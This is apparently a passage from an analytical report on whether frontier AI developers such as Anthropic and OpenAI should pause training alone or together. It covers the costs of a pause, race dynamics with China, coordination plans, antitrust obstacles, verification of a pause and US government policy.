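The US lead in chips is larger than its lead in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold US advantage in compute and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. That estimate covers regulation such as testing, not a halt in training. Most people who want a full pause want China to join it under a treaty.

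Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) doubts that "the lead" is a single thing. China might have better robots and more AI in its factories while the US has the best model, and a country with a slightly better model still needs factories, minerals and engineers to produce drones. Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could make China think it must act before it is too late, provoking the conflict the lead was meant to deter. If so, trying to keep the largest possible lead is itself risky, and a short pause that gives up a little of it may harm the US less than the sums above suggest.

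Amodei replies to the China objection that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz accepts this. The main way is control over chips, and Amodei supports three bills on it. Chip controls would reduce displacement abroad by limiting what China can do, just as a rule for all exchanges reduces displacement at home by limiting what other exchanges can do.

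### Other work in the same company

Activity can shift most directly to other work within the same developer. A developer that stops pretraining can use the chips for smaller experiments, reinforcement learning or running its existing models more. This resembles traders switching from a halted stock to a similar one.

OpenAI's summer pause blocked part of this route. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and cut one class of chip allocation by 59 percent, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). Researchers' use of coding agents still kept rising, and the heaviest users now use more than $7,000 worth of agent work a day. That growth began before the pause, so it is not evidence that the pause caused any of it, but it shows that the tools that speed up research can keep running when one kind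 of training stops.

Anthropic's delay covers less of the work, but the company is also moving people to safety work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved indefinitely before the current transfer of more than 100 people, including several senior leaders. Chips can switch to another job within minutes, but a researcher who has moved to security is not designing the next training run. These transfers probably matter more for displacement inside a company than the six-week delay does.

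### What it costs to stop alone

Idle chips look like the most obvious cost. The analyst Nick Patience puts the computing capacity due to Anthropic over the twelve months from November at about $70 billion. Six weeks of that is worth

$70 billion × 42 ÷ 365 ≈ $8 billion

Anthropic would lose this much only if every chip sat idle. Suppose it had set aside a fifth of its capacity, worth $1.6 billion over the six weeks, for pretraining. It could use those chips to serve customers instead. Patience cites a November survey in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini.

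Anthropic also buys short-term capacity, at higher prices, when demand exceeds its long-term supply. Cape Fear Advisors puts this spending at $5 billion for a quarter, or about $2.3 billion for six weeks. If the pretraining chips are suitable for serving customers, Anthropic could therefore use all of them for that and buy less short-term capacity, and it might even save money at first. The pause would hurt it later, when its next model reaches the market after a rival's.

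A broader stop is more expensive. OpenAI's September pause left it with fewer other uses for its chips, though it could still have used some to serve customers. Its leaders gave no figure for the cost.

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported. The company had gone public eleven days earlier at a value of nearly $1.5 trillion. At that value, the rise would be worth about $100 billion, far more than any plausible saving on chips.

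The rise is poor evidence that the delay was worth $100 billion, though. An economist would normally use the stock's past behaviour to estimate how much it would have risen that day anyway, then subtract that amount, but Anthropic's shares had been trading for little more than a week. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption, so some buyers may have been relieved that the news was only a delay. Others may have liked Amodei's proposals for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals as well.

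The share price is evidence against the claim that investors will always force a developer to keep going, but six weeks is a mild test. Altman seems less sure that public shareholders would be patient. He told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it as a private company.

Stopping can also help a developer keep its staff. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before the delay, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut.

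### Whether the lead passes to less careful developers

Supporters of Anthropic's strategy argue that a careful developer should not stop alone, because somebody less careful would then build the most powerful systems. In a hypothetical example from a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, things go well 80 percent of the time if your company develops the technology quickly but only 60 percent of the time if anyone else in the race does, so stopping permanently would make a good outcome less likely.

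A short pause is a different bet. Suppose it raises the chance of a good outcome under your own company from 80 to 85 percent, but creates a chance *q* that a rival gets there first:

chance of a good outcome = (1 − *q*) × 85% + *q* × 60%

This equals 80 percent when *q* is 20 percent, so the pause is worthwhile if the chance of losing the lead is below 20 percent. Lifland's estimate that a six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days implies that *q* is small, because three days will decide few races between companies that are months apart. But if the pause doesn't improve safety, even a small *q* makes it a mistake.

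The argument also depends on the gap between 80 and 60. Someone who thinks the chance of a good outcome is the same whoever wins would see no loss if another developer took the lead. Every developer can believe it is the careful one, and if all of them do, none will stop. In November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe laboratory.

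The objection is weak for short pauses, but it is much stronger if the pause is long enough for a developer to lose its whole lead, or if the developer's closest rival is plainly more reckless.

### Whether others follow an example

Amodei believes that a developer can also improve its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

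Some cases fit this pattern. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*) that competitors had adopted policies like Anthropic's scaling policy within months. OpenAI's agreements with embedded assessors came about a month after Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access. Neither case proves imitation, since companies facing the same incidents and critics may arrive at the same answer independently. Companies also give up much less by adopting these practices than by pausing.

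If a leading developer weakens its promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, other developers have less reason to keep theirs.

Mowshowitz objects that leading by example requires a company to race towards superintelligence, which makes everyone else race too. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is still far from adequate and that a company in second place can set an example just as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company further back still has some influence, but he writes that the strategy works better for the leader. A company that lost its lead by pausing would therefore still set an example, though a somewhat weaker one.

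Whether rivals join a pause also depends on what they want. Axios called the AI companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. The table compares that with an assurance game, in which each would rather stop if it could be sure the other would too. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the developer making the choice.

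| Developer's choice | Prisoner's dilemma, rival pauses | Prisoner's dilemma, rival continues | Assurance game, rival pauses | Assurance game, rival continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

An example achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer gains by continuing when its rival pauses. In the assurance game, it should pause if it thinks the chance *p* that its rival will pause is above one half:

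4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* > 0.5

A costly pause by one company might push *p* over that line for another. The public statements of 2026 sound more like the assurance game, since people at every large laboratory said they would like to slow down together. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing while it kept training. So far no developer is known to have stopped just because another did. The argument that developers will follow another's example has decent evidence for testing and access but almost none for pauses.

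### Plans to stop together

Alaga and Schuett (2023) set out the most detailed early plan in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. All of them would also stop publishing related research. Work would resume once the danger had been analysed and the developers had met agreed safety thresholds.

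This is close to a regulatory halt, in which one exchange's notice stops trading everywhere. But an exchange halts a security that everybody can identify, while Alaga and Schuett left open what counts as a "similar" model and how bad a test result would have to be to trigger a pause. They wanted a high threshold because a pause is intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass.

The plan has four versions:

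| Version | What makes developers pause | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore it |
| Joint agreement | A promise the participants make to each other | Antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | Contracts with one auditor that tests several developers' models | Developers can refuse to sign |
| Legal duty | A law that requires tests and pauses | It stops at the border |

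Antitrust law is an obstacle because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay new models, they would be doing this, even if their motive was safety. Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers could avoid some of the difficulty by going through a third party. An auditor could tell all its clients to pause, so they would not have to negotiate with each other.

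Amodei wants the government to solve the problem. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), his September essay proposes voluntary industry standards with government mediation and an antitrust waiver, alongside regulation of every US frontier developer. He prefers "checkpoints" based on capability to limits on training compute or on the use of AI in research, which he thinks companies could get around more easily. For example, one checkpoint would require a model that can defeat common containment methods to have certified alignment properties before release.

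Axios reported that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code. It said a credible pause needs a stated trigger, exit condition and decision-maker, which exchanges also publish for their circuit breakers.

In July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have now signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. It says that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to pause now. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would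 like companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved.

Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, spoke against a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay. A slowdown might leave Nvidia's chips unsold, but that does not make his argument wrong. The developers have interests too, since a joint pause would protect the current leaders from each other.

### What verification would have to show

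An exchange can enforce a halt by refusing to match orders, and its records show at once whether anybody traded. No organisation stands in that position for AI. Each developer runs its own training, often on chips in several companies' data centres, so the others would need evidence of at least four things:

- **All the chips:** The records cover every large group of chips the developer owns or rents.
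- **Their use:** The chips did what the records say.
- **No substitution:** Staff did not continue the paused work under another name, such as reinforcement learning.
- **A proper restart:** The developer met the exit condition before it resumed.

Longer pauses require more exact records. Suppose a developer has a million chips and hides 3 percent of them from the auditors. The earlier example, a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, needs 9 million chip-days. In a six-week pause, the 30,000 hidden chips would provide 1.26 million chip-days, only 14 percent of the run, but in a 300-day pause they could finish it.

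Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace, because they can see training as it happens. They are best placed to catch substitution, which chip records alone might miss. But METR's staff at Anthropic can't observe training at Google, so a joint pause would need evaluators at every developer and an agreed way to share findings without revealing trade secrets.

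The companies that rent out chips may be the nearest thing AI has to exchange operators. A few, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, own most of the capacity Anthropic uses. They could confirm how many chips a customer has and whether those chips are in use, but would find it harder to tell what the chips are computing. Some also train frontier models, so they would be policing their competitors.

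Verification between countries is harder still. Parekh reports that Amodei ranked four possible agreements with China by difficulty. Amodei considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible, but thinks it would be hard to give real power to a global body for testing models before release. He thinks a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the US-Soviet treaties that capped nuclear missiles, is on the edge of what is possible, and that a full pause is unlikely soon. Satellites could count missile silos in the 1970s and can find a large data centre today, but they can't see whether it is training a model or serving customers.

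### What the US government has done

The US government has shown that it can stop a developer from selling finished models. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well, according to Parekh. Since then the government has left decisions about training to the companies.

In September, when OpenAI had paused, President Trump opposed a slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised his instincts and argued that a slowdown would help China.

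The White House has been more willing to support the exchange of information. Around the Chinese president's state visit in September, it took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Both measures could make a joint pause easier to arrange, though neither stops any training. Evaluators could check whether a company had stopped, and the two governments could use the hotline to tell each other why it had.

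*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. States have led AI regulation so far. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, while others want it to override state rules. A strict state could act sooner than Congress, but if its law applied only to training done inside the state, developers could rent chips in another state.
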